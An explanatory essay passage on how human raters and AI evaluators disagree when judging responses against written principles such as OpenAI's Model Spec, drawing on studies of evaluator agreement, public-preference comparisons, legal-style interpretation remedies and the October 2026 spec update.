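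Written principles still leave much to the rater's judgment. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each preference choice as an interpretation of what the principles mean in that case and which one takes priority. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a tired user who asks for health advice, where the principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. Raters who rank these principles differently will prefer different answers. In two safety datasets, the researchers found that raters had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

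#### How often evaluators disagree about compliance

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured this kind of disagreement for the Model Spec. They generated requests that force a choice between two reasonable values and collected answers from five OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each read the full Model Spec and judged 5,000 of the answers for compliance. The table gives the agreement between each pair of evaluators. Its last two columns are calculated from those rates and how many answers each evaluator flagged as a violation or unclear.

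| Evaluators | Same verdict | Only the first flags | Only the second flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

The average agreement is 72.3 percent and Fleiss' kappa is 0.42, almost the same as the 72.6 percent and 0.45 for InstructGPT's raters. The written rules clearly did not remove disagreement. A specification may still make a difference, because these evaluators were models and the researchers had chosen difficult requests.

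Claude was the strictest evaluator, flagging 48.1 percent of answers compared with 35.5 percent for o3. But strictness alone can't explain the disagreement, since 9.9 percent of all answers were flagged by o3 and not by Claude.

The evaluators often read the same rule differently. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. The evaluator o3 considered the answer compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude objected that deliberately leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be factually accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements arose because the evaluators interpreted the rules differently rather than because one of them had missed something.

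How evaluators' judgments are combined can greatly change the result. For the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed 9.7 percent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 percent of the time when one evaluator's objection was enough to fail an answer.

Compliance also leaves out differences that users care about. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. The evaluators passed them all, although some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others only refused.

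#### Comparing a specification with public preferences

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested whether people agree with the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts, mostly on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. A version of GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time, but less often on political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

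If that figure counts pairs of responses, the participants must have agreed with each other on at least 68 percent of them. But an average of 80 percent could mean either that everyone agreed with the Model Spec four times out of five or that, as in the example pool, four people in five always agreed with it and the rest never did. OpenAI left disagreement among participants to future research.

The ranking model is also an imperfect stand-in for the Model Spec. OpenAI calls the Spec "inherently underspecified" and notes that another model might interpret it differently. Some of the 80 percent could also reflect earlier training on human preferences rather than the Spec itself.

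OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to its specification and adopted some of them. It rejected or postponed others, partly because people had judged single responses without considering wider effects such as mass political persuasion. A specification can differ from public preferences on purpose, so agreement with the public is a poor test of whether a model complies with it.

#### Making interpretations more consistent

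*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two remedies from law. The first is to rewrite rules that a panel of models interprets differently, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute. The second is to tell the models how to interpret rules, as legal principles of interpretation do for judges. Both remedies made verdicts more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. However, greater consistency shows only that the verdicts are more reliable, since a panel can agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rule never intended.

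When raters differ, a specification has an advantage over taste because the people who wrote it can say what they meant. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses this advantage. OpenAI researchers reviewed 596 test prompts, each with a short rubric explaining what compliance meant for that prompt. They also labeled hypothetical responses by hand and checked that the rubric led to the same verdicts. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each model's response five times, and the median grade determined whether the response counted as compliant.

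GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82 percent and GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations occur.

A system could in principle comply with a clear specification 100 percent of the time, so disagreement about preferences sets no ceiling on compliance, but disagreement about interpretation limits what a compliance score can show. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the three evaluators were unanimous on about 58 percent of answers, so nobody could predict a randomly chosen evaluator's verdict more than 86 percent of the time. Claude judged 52 percent of the same answers compliant, while o3 judged 64.5 percent compliant. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, although OpenAI's rubrics should reduce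 such differences.

A developer who wants a compliance threshold could ask several of the specification's writers to judge the same responses independently. A system should comply almost every time in cases where they agree, but the specification needs revision before scores on the other cases are very informative.

#### The October 2026 Model Spec

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec combines several of the five standards. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, organizes the spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under this version, models should also use judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

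Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because the right style depends on a user's language, culture and personal preferences. Objectivity remains a firmer default. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but a model should not adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. A rater's preference is therefore good evidence of whether an answer is the right length, but much weaker evidence of whether it should have agreed with the user.

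The five values can also conflict. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says that current models do not yet fully follow the document. Having several evaluators judge the same difficult responses under both the old and new texts would show whether the reliance on judgment has made it harder to agree on compliance.
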